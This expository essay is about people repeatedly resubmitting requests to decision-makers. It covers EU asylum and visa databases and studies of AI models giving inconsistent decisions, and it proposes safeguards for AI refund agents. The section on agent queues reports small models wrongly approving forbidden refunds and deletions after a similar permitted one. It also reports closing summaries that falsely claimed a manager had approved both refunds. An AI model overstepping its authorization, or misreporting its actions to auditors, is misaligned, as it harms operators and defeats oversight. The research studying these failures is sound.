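Under the rules that applied until 2026, each country took the fingerprints of asylum applicants aged 14 or over and sent them to the central system, which compared them with those already there. A match showed where and when the person had applied before, but not whether that country had refused the claim. It helped determine which country was responsible under the Dublin rules, but didn't decide the new claim. The second country had two months to ask the first to take the person back. The first then had two weeks to reply, and was treated as having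 agreed if it didn't. Sending the person back to the first country resembles the Michigan court's practice of returning a refiled suit to its original judge.

The second country then normally had six months to carry out the transfer, or up to 18 if the person absconded. If it missed the deadline, it became responsible for the application. An applicant who avoided transfer for long enough could therefore get a decision from the second country. The database recognized people reliably, but the European Commission's 2016 evaluation of the Dublin rules found that countries carried out only a minority of the transfers they had agreed.

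Records were also incomplete, and a later check cannot match a person whom the first country never recorded. In December 2015 the Commission began legal proceedings against Greece, Italy and Croatia for not registering arrivals. It reported that Greece had fingerprinted about 121,000 of the nearly 500,000 people who had entered the country irregularly since July 20.

The Visa Information System, in operation since 2011, does the same job for short-stay visas to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. Applicants are supposed to apply to their main destination country, but some apply to a more lenient one or try a second consulate after a refusal, which officials call visa shopping. The system stores each applicant's photograph, fingerprints and earlier applications, visas and refusals, with the reasons for refusal, generally for five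 years. Consulates must consult it for every application. EU visa law prohibits them from automatically refusing someone because of an earlier refusal and requires them to assess the new application on all the available information.

The Commission's 2016 evaluation credited the visa system with helping consulates fight visa shopping and fraud, but also reported problems with data quality. The European Court of Auditors (2019), in *EU Information Systems Supporting Border Control*, likewise found that countries didn't always enter complete data on time. Neither body had a comparison like Buchmueller and Carey's, so we don't know how many repeat applications the system prevents.

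The EU's new migration rules, which began to apply in mid-2026, expand the records in Eurodac and change what happens after a match. Countries now register children from the age of six and add facial images, names and copies of identity documents to the fingerprints. The system links all records of one person, so officials can count people as well as applications, and it can show that a country has rejected a claim. A country that finds a match now notifies the responsible country instead of asking it to take the person back. If the person absconds, the deadline for transfer can extend to three years, which makes it harder to avoid transfer by waiting for the deadline to pass.

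The new procedure rules also treat a claim as a repeat if any member state has finally rejected an earlier one, and a repeat claim without relevant new elements is inadmissible. The EU's Court of Justice had already allowed countries to treat claims this way in December 2024. Eurodac used to determine mainly where someone could apply for asylum, but together with the new rules it now also helps limit how often they can apply. After only a few months of operation, it is too early to tell whether countries are carrying out more transfers or receiving fewer repeat claims.

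### What linkage needs in order to work

These systems differ on four conditions that determine whether linked records can stop repeated draws.

| Condition | Prescription databases | Eurodac before 2026 | Visa Information System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable identity | Name, birth date and similar details | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and photograph |
| Full coverage | Usually one state, with some sharing | Many countries, but some failed to register arrivals | Schengen consulates |
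| Duty to look | Only in some states | Yes | Yes |
| Rule for an earlier refusal | None, since a refusal leaves no entry | Return to the responsible country | Evidence, but not an automatic refusal |

A prescription database holds only drugs that a pharmacy dispensed. If four doctors refuse a patient, the fifth sees no record of the refusals. Those records are enough to catch someone who collects many prescriptions, but they wouldn't catch Trosko, whose first call produced nothing that such a database would store. A system meant to stop people from asking until someone agrees has to record refusals as well.

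A partial duty to check the record protects less than it seems to, because a refused applicant can keep trying until a decision-maker who doesn't check approves them. Take the earlier example of undeserving applicants who pass 10 percent of the time, and suppose that any decision-maker who checks the record refuses applicants who were refused before. Over five attempts, 41 percent of the undeserving get through if nobody checks and 10 percent if everyone does. If each decision-maker checks half the time, 27 percent get through.

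Identity is the hardest of the four conditions to meet without fingerprints. The wiretap law instead requires applicants to list their own earlier applications, but that works only if they have a lot to lose by lying.

### Privacy, and the refusal that follows the applicant

To link records, an institution must keep sensitive information about many people in order to catch a few. A prescription history can reveal an illness, and an asylum record can endanger someone if their government obtains it. Institutions also find new uses for such databases. The EU created Eurodac to decide which country handles an asylum claim, and since 2015 police forces have been able to search it when investigating serious crimes.

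Defenders reply that a database can store less data and delete it sooner. A consulate needs to know whether another consulate refused the applicant last month and why, but not her whole travel history. Strict limits on access also help, although legislators can loosen them later, as they did with Eurodac. The objection is strongest where the stakes are low. For example, an airline would have trouble justifying taking fingerprints to avoid giving out a few undeserved tickets.

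The other objection is that a wrong first refusal can count against the applicant in every later application. If later decision-makers copy it, linking records has the same effect as a finality rule, but they can still correct the mistake if they treat the refusal only as evidence. The visa law's ban on automatic refusals is meant to keep such corrections possible. A ban can't stop a busy official from quietly deferring to a colleague, but an office could have her record her own view of the file before she opens the earlier decision.

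The applicant also needs to see the reasons for the refusal, so that she can correct a false document or an error about who she is. If decision-makers differ in leniency, the record should also show who refused her, because in the office with five examiners, a refusal from the one who grants 20 percent of requests is weaker evidence against a request than one from the examiner who grants 60 percent.

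## Experiments that put the same case to an AI model again

Researchers can rarely show a human official the same file twice, but they can send an AI model the same case twenty times and count how often it gives each answer. If the wording and the model stay the same, any difference between the answers is occasion variation.

### Twenty answers to one legal question

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models from 2024 to decide 500 cases on which US federal appeals judges had disagreed. OpenAI's model o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the real opinions in training. Each model got every case 20 times in identical words, with the temperature set to zero.

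A case counted as unstable if the 20 answers didn't all favor the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A 19-to-1 split counts the same as an even one, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable cases were close to unanimous. The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, on 50 of the cases. It was unstable on 14 of them, probably a lower rate than GPT-4o's, so a low temperature isn't the only thing that makes answers repeatable.

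A legal expert compared a model's opposite answers to the same case and found that they differed only in how they weighed the same arguments, and that neither analysis was unsound. The models agreed with the actual court about half the time, which is unsurprising for cases that divided the judges.

Switching from Claude 3.5 to another model changed the answer more often than asking Claude 3.5 again. Even if its answers had split ten to ten on every unstable case, two of its answers to the same case would have differed only about 6 percent of the time. Its answers differed from GPT-4o's 21 percent of the time and from Gemini 1.5's 30 percent of the time. The models were also mostly unstable on different cases. Only 24 of the 500 cases were unstable for all three, though that is about twice as many as expected by chance.

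### Where the wavering is concentrated

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI models that judge other models' work. Such a judge typically reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. No applicant is involved, but the judge chooses between fixed answers, and researchers can repeat the choice thousands of times.

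In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four AI judges from Google and Anthropic ten times on the same comparisons, with the temperature at zero and the model version fixed. In a pilot with 50 questions, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 6.4 percent of the time on average. In the full study, the rate was 4.9 percent over 5,000 comparisons from one benchmark and 5.3 percent over 8,050 from another.

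Those averages combine a large stable group of comparisons with a small unstable one. On the first benchmark, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 percent of the comparisons. On the other 12.5 percent, two runs picked at random disagreed about 40 percent of the time. If every comparison had been equally likely to flip, ten runs would have produced both verdicts on about 23 percent of them, nearly twice the actual share. Asking such a model ten times therefore gains someone almost nothing unless their case is close, when it may gain them a lot.

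AI judges from the same company can differ widely in consistency. On the second benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.24 percent of the time, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed 9.7 percent of the time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports a flip rate of 13.6 percent. This is the share of runs that went against the majority verdict, so it isn't comparable with Ayyagari's figures. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged 29 pairs of deliberately well-matched answers 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The typical pair had a flip rate of 4 to 6 percent, but the highest was 56 percent. The order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, and GPT-4o mini tended to pick whichever came first, so some of the flips may reflect the order.

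An operator could respond by running the model several times on each request and taking the majority decision. In Yagubyan's data, the majority decision of 11 runs matched that of all 50 with 95 percent probability on average. Suppose a request has a 30 percent chance of approval in a single run. Its chance of approval in at least six of 11 runs is about 8 percent, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about a third of the time, instead of 83 percent of the time without voting. But voting doesn't change the odds for a request with an even chance of approval, and it makes every decision cost eleven times as much.

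Tests of models from 2026 also find that changes happen mostly on close calls. Some use decision models, which return a choice and its probability instead of a written answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model, Jev, checked five times whether answers met a grading criterion. In one set, its verdict changed at least once on 2.9 percent of the items, and for each of those its average probability that the answer met the criterion was between 40 and 60 percent. In a small check, GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items.

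*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five decision models. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96 percent of them. Fifty repeats are too few to rule out that a model changes its choice a few percent of the time, but resubmitting an unchanged case clearly offers less to gain with these models than with the older ones.

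Rewording can also change a verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the two judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25 percent of the cases tested. These changes were to the judges' instructions, not to an applicant's request.

### Whole tasks, repeated

Besides deciding whether to grant a refund, a refund agent has to find the order, read the policy and change the right record, and each step can go differently on another run. In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, an AI agent handles such tasks for a simulated customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a frequent flyer who wants an earlier flight. The agent can look up reservations and policies while it talks to the customer.

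τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. An older measure, pass@k, gives the chance that it succeeds at least once, which is the earlier formula for repeated draws averaged over tasks. If p_u is the chance of success on task u in one attempt, then

pass^k = average of p_u^k.

The two measures are equal when the agent makes one attempt. As the number of attempts, k, increases, the difference between them grows, unless the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task.

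According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task was 25 percent. If it had had a 61 percent chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been 2 percent. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and only sometimes or almost never on others.

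Later models do better. *GRADUS* (2026) gives results for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks:

| Model | One attempt | All of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84% | 73% |

For newer models, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, the share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.9 percent, compared with 58.3 percent on a single attempt, so most of its successes came on tasks that it almost never got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once on 86.8 percent of the tasks, but its pass^20 was only 22.0 percent, so on about two-thirds or more of the tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

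These scores exaggerate what a shopper could gain because they count every kind of failure, including those that aren't lenient, such as changing the wrong reservation. The measure directly captures the gain from shopping only when the right outcome is a refusal and the only possible mistake is to approve. In those cases, 1 − pass^k is the chance that someone who asks k times gets at least one wrongful approval.

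*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to this by separating tasks where an agent should go ahead from tasks where it should stop. GLM-5.3-Flash got 54 percent of the go-ahead tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 31 percent right all three times. On the stop tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same score on both measures, so whether it got a task right never changed across the three attempts.

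### Showing the model past decisions

An operator can also give an AI agent precedents. Software looks up similar past cases and adds them and their outcomes to the model's context, along with the written policy.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how such cases affect a decision. Their main experiment used nine public policies, including Apple's warranty, Airbnb's refund rules and the IRS's grounds for waiving penalties. One researcher paraphrased each policy as five or six numbered rules and wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times. It gave the same answer every time on nearly four-fifths of them, and the 65 on which its answers varied became the test requests.

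For each test request, the researcher wrote six near-copies that changed between one and five details. The researcher judged that the rules favored approving three of the copies and denying the other three. DeepSeek then decided the original request with three of these copies presented as past cases. The copies were all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or shown without decisions. The written rules, the facts of the request and the instruction to apply those rules to those facts stayed the same throughout.

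One request came from a customer of Steam, the online game store. He had bought a cooperative survival game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. An update had since removed the online co-op mode that the store page advertised. The paraphrased policy grants a refund within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played for less than two hours, and it leaves other requests to discretionary review. He had played for an hour too long, so his request fell under discretionary review.

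The three past cases included the same complaint about the missing co-op mode, but each had a problem the original request didn't have. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes for games by outside developers. Another had been banned from the game for cheating, which forfeits the refund. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours.

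| What DeepSeek saw with the request | Approvals in six tries |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 1 |
| Three past cases marked DENY | 0 |
| The same cases marked APPROVE | 6 |
| The same cases with no decision | 0 |

If the true chance without past cases was one in six, a customer who asked five times would get the refund about 60 percent of the time. Asking again looks pointless when the model sees the past denials, but six tries are too few to be sure, because a request with a one-in-five chance would fail six times in a row about a quarter of the time. When the model sees the past approvals, the customer would probably need to ask only once. DeepSeek's explanation cited the "similar past cases", even though at least two of the three customers in those cases had no right to a refund under the policy.

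Across all 65 requests, with six decisions per request under each condition, the approval rates were:

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 38.5 percentage points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase on these requests was 32.7 points. On a separate set of invented policies, the effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

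The researchers chose requests on which past cases could change the decision. In a test that also included other requests, changing the recorded decisions had no detectable effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no past cases. All the requests were written for the study rather than taken from real customers. The 41.7-point effect therefore applies to close calls, and it doesn't measure how common they are among a company's real requests.

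### Why good precedents can lower approvals

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect from their recorded decisions. When the past cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved about 26 percentage points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21 points.

The model may use the past cases to find what the new request lacks, much as a lawyer distinguishes a precedent. A customer who played for three hours stands out beside three customers who played for less than two hours. Another possibility is that strong cases make any request next to them look weaker by contrast. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

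The effect evidently wasn't just a correction toward the right answer. If the model were only noticing real weaknesses, the drop should appear mainly on requests that deserve denial. Three people independently judged 40 of the requests by the written rules, then agreed on a consensus. The drop was about 25 points on requests they would approve and 23 on those they would deny, though these estimates are imprecise.

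Giving a model past cases to make its decisions consistent can also make it stricter. DeepSeek approved 55.1 percent of the requests without past cases. With correctly decided past cases, it approved 44.1 percent if those cases were approvals and 28.7 percent if they were denials.

In a separate test with the invented policies, a keyword search retrieved three past cases for DeepSeek to see as it decided each close call. When the researchers reran the same request unchanged, the decision differed 14.7 percent of the time, so resampling could still change some outcomes.

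Changing the model may produce consistent answers in more of these cases, though answers in other cases may then vary. Luna gave the same answer all six times on 45 of the 65 requests where DeepSeek's answers had varied. The older models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested also differed in which cases they answered inconsistently.

The recorded decisions mattered much more when the past cases were near-copies of the request. Changing the decisions then moved approvals by 43 points, compared with 9 when Yao and colleagues used near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Chance could almost explain the 9-point change. In that test, the facts still lowered approvals by 22 points.

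Someone who asks again creates this kind of near-copy. If the system stores its first refusal and retrieves it the second time, the refusal will probably count against her. If it stores a lucky approval instead, everyone with a similar request may benefit from the mistake.

Operators could have a model check old decisions before showing them. Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the stored decisions, then had DeepSeek or Haiku decide each retrieved case again from its facts. They had aimed to cut the resulting shift by at least 70 percent, but their four versions of the check cut it by an estimated 31 to 50 percent, and chance could explain even that. The score also counted the checkers' own errors. An additional analysis of only the planted mistakes suggested that checking removed most of their effect. Hiding the old decisions worked about as well against random mistakes, but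 less well when the mistakes were in the cases the search was most likely to retrieve.

### One correct approval, then a wrong one

A model that handles many requests in one session also has its earlier decisions in its context. Tian and colleagues tested whether a correct approval could lead to a wrong one later in the same session. They used 13 models from nine developers. All were open-weight, meaning their developers publish them for others to run, and small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

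Each model worked through a queue of ten items and could carry out each request, skip it or ask the user. In the refund queue, the seventh item was a refund above the agent's limit that no manager had approved. The third was either an ordinary refund or another large one that a named manager had approved. Paying it was correct either way, and the rest of the queue was the same. Other queues involved deleting files, some under a legal hold, and removing software packages, some still in use.

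Nemotron-3.5 wrongly approved the seventh item in 5 percent of sessions after an ordinary third item, but in 53 percent after the similar one. The rate rose in all 13 models, though by very different amounts. In Seed-OSS-36B, wrong approvals rose only from zero to four in 1,536 sessions.

Tian and colleagues then gave nine of the models the same forbidden request ten times, each time in a fresh session. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong approval for six of them.

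| Model | Without the similar item | With the similar item |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 17.7% | 74.7% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.8% | 44.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 6.9% |

Nemotron-3.5 had the largest increase, but Cascade-2 was the least safe in both columns. Starting a new session didn't fix the problem, because each session replayed the same queue, including the correct approval that caused it. About a quarter of the forbidden requests still never got through Nemotron-3.5 in ten sessions.

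These queues were synthetic, and other AI models rather than people checked which items were forbidden. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off, but with reasoning on, Nemotron-3.5's risk over ten sessions still rose from 15 to 42 percent. The effect also appeared in τ²-bench's telecom tasks after the researchers added a rule against restoring certain suspended phone lines. Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 18 of 384 sessions after an ordinary change and in 237 after correctly restoring a similar line. The tests don't show whether the largest commercial models have the same weakness.

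### What the model carries over

To find out what caused the wrong approvals, Tian and colleagues edited the session history, replacing the model's correct approval of the third item with a skip and leaving the item itself unchanged. The model then skipped the seventh item more often. When the third item was an ordinary one, the same edit had only about a fifth of the effect. This is good evidence that the model was copying its earlier action on a similar item.

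One similar approval was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little. The effect persisted even when the approval came eight items earlier, and it generally grew as the two items became more alike. For example, Qwen3.5-4B never paid a forbidden $2,400 refund without a precedent, but it did so 14 percent of the time after correctly paying a $210 refund and 56 percent of the time after paying one of $2,150.

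The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two of the models, and it could still tell a forbidden item from an ordinary one after the precedent, so the models had not simply missed the warning on the forbidden item. But when the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most models wrote that the forbidden item was allowed. In some closing summaries, models also wrote that a manager had approved both large refunds, when a manager had approved only one, so an auditor who relied on such a summary would find nothing wrong.

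These results seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that correctly approved cases made the next approval less likely. But DeepSeek started with about an even chance of approving its close calls, while most of the small models almost never approved the forbidden item without a precedent, so their approval rates could hardly fall. DeepSeek also had numbered rules to apply, while the small models had to infer the restriction from each item's record.

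Whether a model made the earlier decisions itself may also matter. The small models had made the earlier approvals themselves, while DeepSeek usually read earlier decisions from a database. In a smaller test, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek decide three clear cases itself before a close call. It approved the close call 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, a difference that chance could explain. Only a test of both designs on the same models could show which of these differences matters.

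### Ways to stop the copying

The most effective change to the session was to write each item's status beside it, for example that a large refund had no manager's approval. This removed at least 87 percent of the effect in every model tested. But an operator who already has that information can block the refund with ordinary software, without the model's judgment.

Another remedy is to have the same model check each approval in a fresh context, without the earlier items. The check removed the whole effect in Qwen3.5-4B but none of it in granite-4.2-8B. It also needed an extra call for each approval and made the agents ask users more questions. An instruction to check each item's status worked in one experiment and failed in another.

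Tian and colleagues had more success with training. They recorded how Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models, handled queues that contained both a permitted item and a similar forbidden one, then trained eleven other models to imitate its decisions. After training, the models wrongly approved almost no items in new queues of the same kinds and still approved the permitted items at least as often as before. The training also worked for most models on two kinds of task it had left out, but not for Cascade-2 or Jais-3-7B.

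The permitted items were essential to the training. When the researchers left them out, granite-4.2-8B avoided a wrong approval in only 42 percent of sessions, down from 82 percent before any training.

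## Which rules carry over to AI agents

Even a well-trained model answers some close cases differently from one attempt to the next, and a customer can ask again as often as she likes. An operator that wants the first answer to count therefore needs rules outside the model. The six rules against shopping depend on facts about people and institutions. For example, a judge usually keeps a case assigned to her, and a court keeps a copy of its judgment. An AI agent that starts every session afresh keeps neither the case nor a record of its decision unless its operator arranges it.

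The evidence for applying these rules to AI agents is stronger for some than for others. Engineers have measured ways to make a model give the same answer to the same input, and researchers have measured how past cases change a model's new decisions. The case for using finality rules, linked records, fees and appeals with AI agents rests mainly on arithmetic and on experience with human decision-makers.

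### Random assignment

Random assignment is useful in court because judges differ and plaintiffs know how they differ. It works because a plaintiff has to keep the judge she draws. If every request goes to the same model, nobody can pick a lenient decision-maker, so random assignment would prevent nothing. The model's answers are already sampled at random, and anyone who asks again gets a new sample.

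The rule still matters where users can choose among models or channels. A company may run one model in its app and another on its phone line, or let customers switch between a fast model and a slower one. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested often disagreed with each other, so having a choice can benefit a customer. She doesn't need statistics to take advantage of it, because she can try both.

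The company also has to decide how often to draw. Suppose one model approves a doubtful claim 2 percent of the time, another approves it 20 percent of the time, and the claimant tries ten times.

| How the claim reaches a model | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|
| The claimant always picks the lenient model | 89% |
| The company draws a model for every session | 69% |
| The company draws a model once for each claim | 54% |

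The company should therefore compute the assignment from the order number, so every session about that order reaches the same model, just as a refiled suit in Michigan returns to its first judge. But a 54 percent chance is still far higher than the 11 percent chance from a single try.

### Making the model repeatable

An operator could try to make an agent give the same answer to the same request every time, but setting the temperature to zero isn't enough. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes from moment to moment. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote that this varying load is "the primary reason nearly all LLM inference endpoints are nondeterministic" (quoted in Willison 2025).

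The load matters because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The batch size affects how the chip groups its additions. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the output may differ. The number of other people using the server at the time can therefore change the outcome of a close refund claim.

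The lab rewrote the affected operations so that the order of additions for one request no longer depends on the batch, a property engineers call batch invariance. In the lab's test, 1,000 repeats of one prompt produced 80 different answers before the change and one after it.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the lab's method. In 50 trials of each test prompt, SGLang's ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while its repeatable mode always produced one. The first versions were slow. SGLang's repeatable mode was 34 percent slower on average, compared with 62 percent for the lab's own version. LMSYS recommended the SGLang mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

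The overhead of making answers repeatable has since fallen. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems. The paper's own system prevents such changes and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead control the shape or size of the batch. An operator may not need repeatability for everything. LLM-42, a method described in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), adds overhead roughly in proportion to the share of traffic that needs repeatable answers. A refund desk could use it only for the step that decides a claim.

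Engineers have shown that a model can give exactly the same answer to the same request, but we can only infer how this affects shopping. Xin and colleagues treat an answer as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the installation it runs on and the other requests in the batch. The seed is a number that determines the random draws. Batch invariance removes only the influence of the other requests. If the operator picks a new seed for every session, someone can still get a different answer by starting a new session. If the operator computes the seed from the order number, someone who sends the same words about the same order gets the same answer, even at a temperature above zero.

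A claimant can still reword her request. Earlier work reviewed by Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* found that a model's answers can vary with the wording of a question, even at a temperature of zero or with the same documents supplied. They trained a small Llama 3 model to give more consistent job and investment advice, using prompts that differed in details such as the user's gender, and report that its answers varied less. This suggests that training can help, but it doesn't show that a model would stay consistent when a claimant keeps rewording her request to get the decision she wants.

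The operator could also hide the claimant's wording from the model that decides. One step would turn her message into a form with the order number, the date, the amount and a reason from a fixed list, and a second step would decide from the form alone. Rewording the message would then help her only if it changed the form. But if a model fills in the form, its choice of reason may vary too, so the operator would have to test both steps.

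If a model is repeatable, an eligible claimant it wrongly refuses will be refused each time she resubmits the same request. Her best remedy may be to reword the request, which the operator wants to discourage. She needs an appeal as much as she would under a finality rule.

### Storing the first decision

A court's judgment applies to a specific claim and specific parties. It blocks a second suit because the court keeps a record of it and the defendant can cite it. With an AI agent, there is no defendant to cite an earlier decision, so the agent's operator has to keep a record of it.

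A rule that the first decision is final carries over to AI agents if the operator stores that decision under the claim or order number. Storing it under the session wouldn't work, because a shopper can start a new session at any time. Ordinary software looks up the number before passing a request to the model. If it finds no decision, it gets one from the model and saves it with the reasons. If it finds a refusal, it returns that refusal and offers an appeal. The model never receives the second request, so the chance that it would have approved that request doesn't matter.

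Relying on a stored refusal is safer than showing the model its earlier refusal and letting it decide again, because it might decide differently the second time. A stored decision also still applies after the operator replaces the model. Without one, even if a model always answers the same request the same way, a refused claimant could try again after the next update.

The ways around finality rules in courts and call centers have close parallels here:

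- **Copies sent at once.** Geoffrey Fieger filed several near-identical suits and kept the one he liked. A claimant could open ten sessions in the same second, and none of them would find an earlier decision. The software has to lock the order before it asks the model, so that the other nine sessions wait for the result.
- **Leaving before the decision.** The Alabama lawyers dropped their suits before the judge had ruled. A claimant could describe her problem without giving an order number, see how the agent reacts, and start over with a better story. The agent should therefore ask for the number before it says anything about the likely outcome.
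- **Splitting or renaming the claim.** A claimant who fails with "it arrived late" could return with "it arrived damaged". If the software stores decisions by order and reason, each new reason buys a new draw. If it stores them by order alone, it blocks the customer whose kettle first arrived late and then broke.

The last problem is deciding what counts as new matter. The law on repeat asylum claims requires relevant new elements, and in English planning law the test is whether anything significant has changed. A refund desk could require a verifiable fact or document that wasn't in the record the first time, such as a courier's admission that it lost the parcel. New wording shouldn't count, since an AI model can rewrite a complaint endlessly.

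Stored decisions can also serve as precedents for other claims, but they don't bind a model as an appeals court's ruling binds a trial judge. DeepSeek's decisions still varied between identical runs when it was given past cases, so precedent is a poor substitute for a finality rule. An operator that has both should treat only decisions a reviewer has confirmed as precedents, so that mistakes don't spread to other claims.

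### Knowing who is asking

Linked records limited shopping most where decision-makers could reliably identify the applicant and had to check the records. For an AI agent's operator, identifying the applicant is harder than checking the records. Checking is easier for the operator than for a medical practice, because software will look up every request. The software can also record refusals, which prescription databases don't.

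An order number is usually enough to link repeated refund requests, since it identifies one purchase no matter who asks. But some requests have no such number. Someone who wants a free trial, a hardship payment or advice on whether a landlord may keep her deposit can open a second account with another email address, and the agent will treat her as a new person.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that many of the usual ways of telling people apart online fail against capable AI systems, exclude some people, or reveal too much about the user. The methods they examine include phone numbers, card checks, live video calls and puzzles meant to stop bots. They propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who she is.

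The system has two requirements. First, the issuer, which could be a government, gives each person at most one credential, after a check that includes an offline step such as appearing in person. Second, neither the issuer nor the services can connect the pseudonyms a person uses at different services, even if they cooperate. When she signs up for a service, her device proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The service sees only a pseudonym, which would be the same if she signed up there again but is different at every other service.

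A service could store a refusal under such a pseudonym and recognize the same person behind a second account without learning her name. But the protection that hides her activity also prevents the next company she tries from seeing the first one's refusal. The credential therefore stops repeated attempts at one service but doesn't stop her from going elsewhere. Consulates that want to see each other's visa refusals would need a more intrusive system.

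Each issuer limits a person to one credential, but Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers so that no single institution controls access. A service that accepts credentials from three issuers might therefore give the same person three identities, and a determined shopper might borrow more from friends. These weaknesses matter less for refunds than for elections, because three tries at a refund help a shopper much less than fifty would.

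Requiring credentials can burden honest users too. In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), Adler and colleagues list unequal access, weaker free expression if people doubt the system's privacy, the power of issuers and services, and attacks or errors. Someone who can't get a credential might be unable to make a request at all. The paper describes one approach that uses iris patterns, though Adler and colleagues don't think credentials need biometrics. An eye scan would be excessive for a $50 refund, but an office that distributes limited hardship payments has a better case for strict identification, provided that people can prove who they are in some other way.

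Applicants may also send AI agents. To limit repeated draws, an agent's identifier has to lead back to the person or claim behind it, because one person can run fifty copies, each with its own number. Adler and colleagues say credentials could reduce deception by agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. They also call for new ways to establish trust in agents, comparable to HTTPS, which lets a browser check that it has reached the right website. The effect of these proposals on shopping is untested.

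### Fees and limits when applicants use AI too

Many institutions have never needed fees to discourage repeated requests, because asking already takes time. But an applicant whose AI agent does the asking spends almost no time on it. If each request has a 5 percent chance of winning a $100 refund, another try is worth making whenever it costs less than $5, and an agent can make one for much less.

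Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies what this does to institutions where people review the submissions and anyone may submit, such as patent offices and scientific journals. He reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Careful review is possible only if

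V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of submissions, L the reviewer time that each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. A limit on submissions has a more lasting effect because it slows the growth itself.

An AI agent can answer far more requests than a team of people, so the constraint applies mainly to the staff who hear appeals from its decisions. They would face applicants whose software can appeal every refusal within seconds.

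Naito argues that a limit on submissions is useless without an identity check, because people can evade it by opening more accounts. He gives the example of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, which in 2026 began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. He also argues that each submission has to cost something. A monthly subscription, for example, doesn't discourage a customer's tenth request, because the price is the same however often they ask.

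He also has doubts about charging fees, because a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would shut out many other applicants. He therefore considers requiring people to wait at an office that checks their identity at the start and end. Like a fee, a short wait can discourage a weak claim but not a strong one. The claimant would have to wait in person, because her AI agent's time is nearly free.

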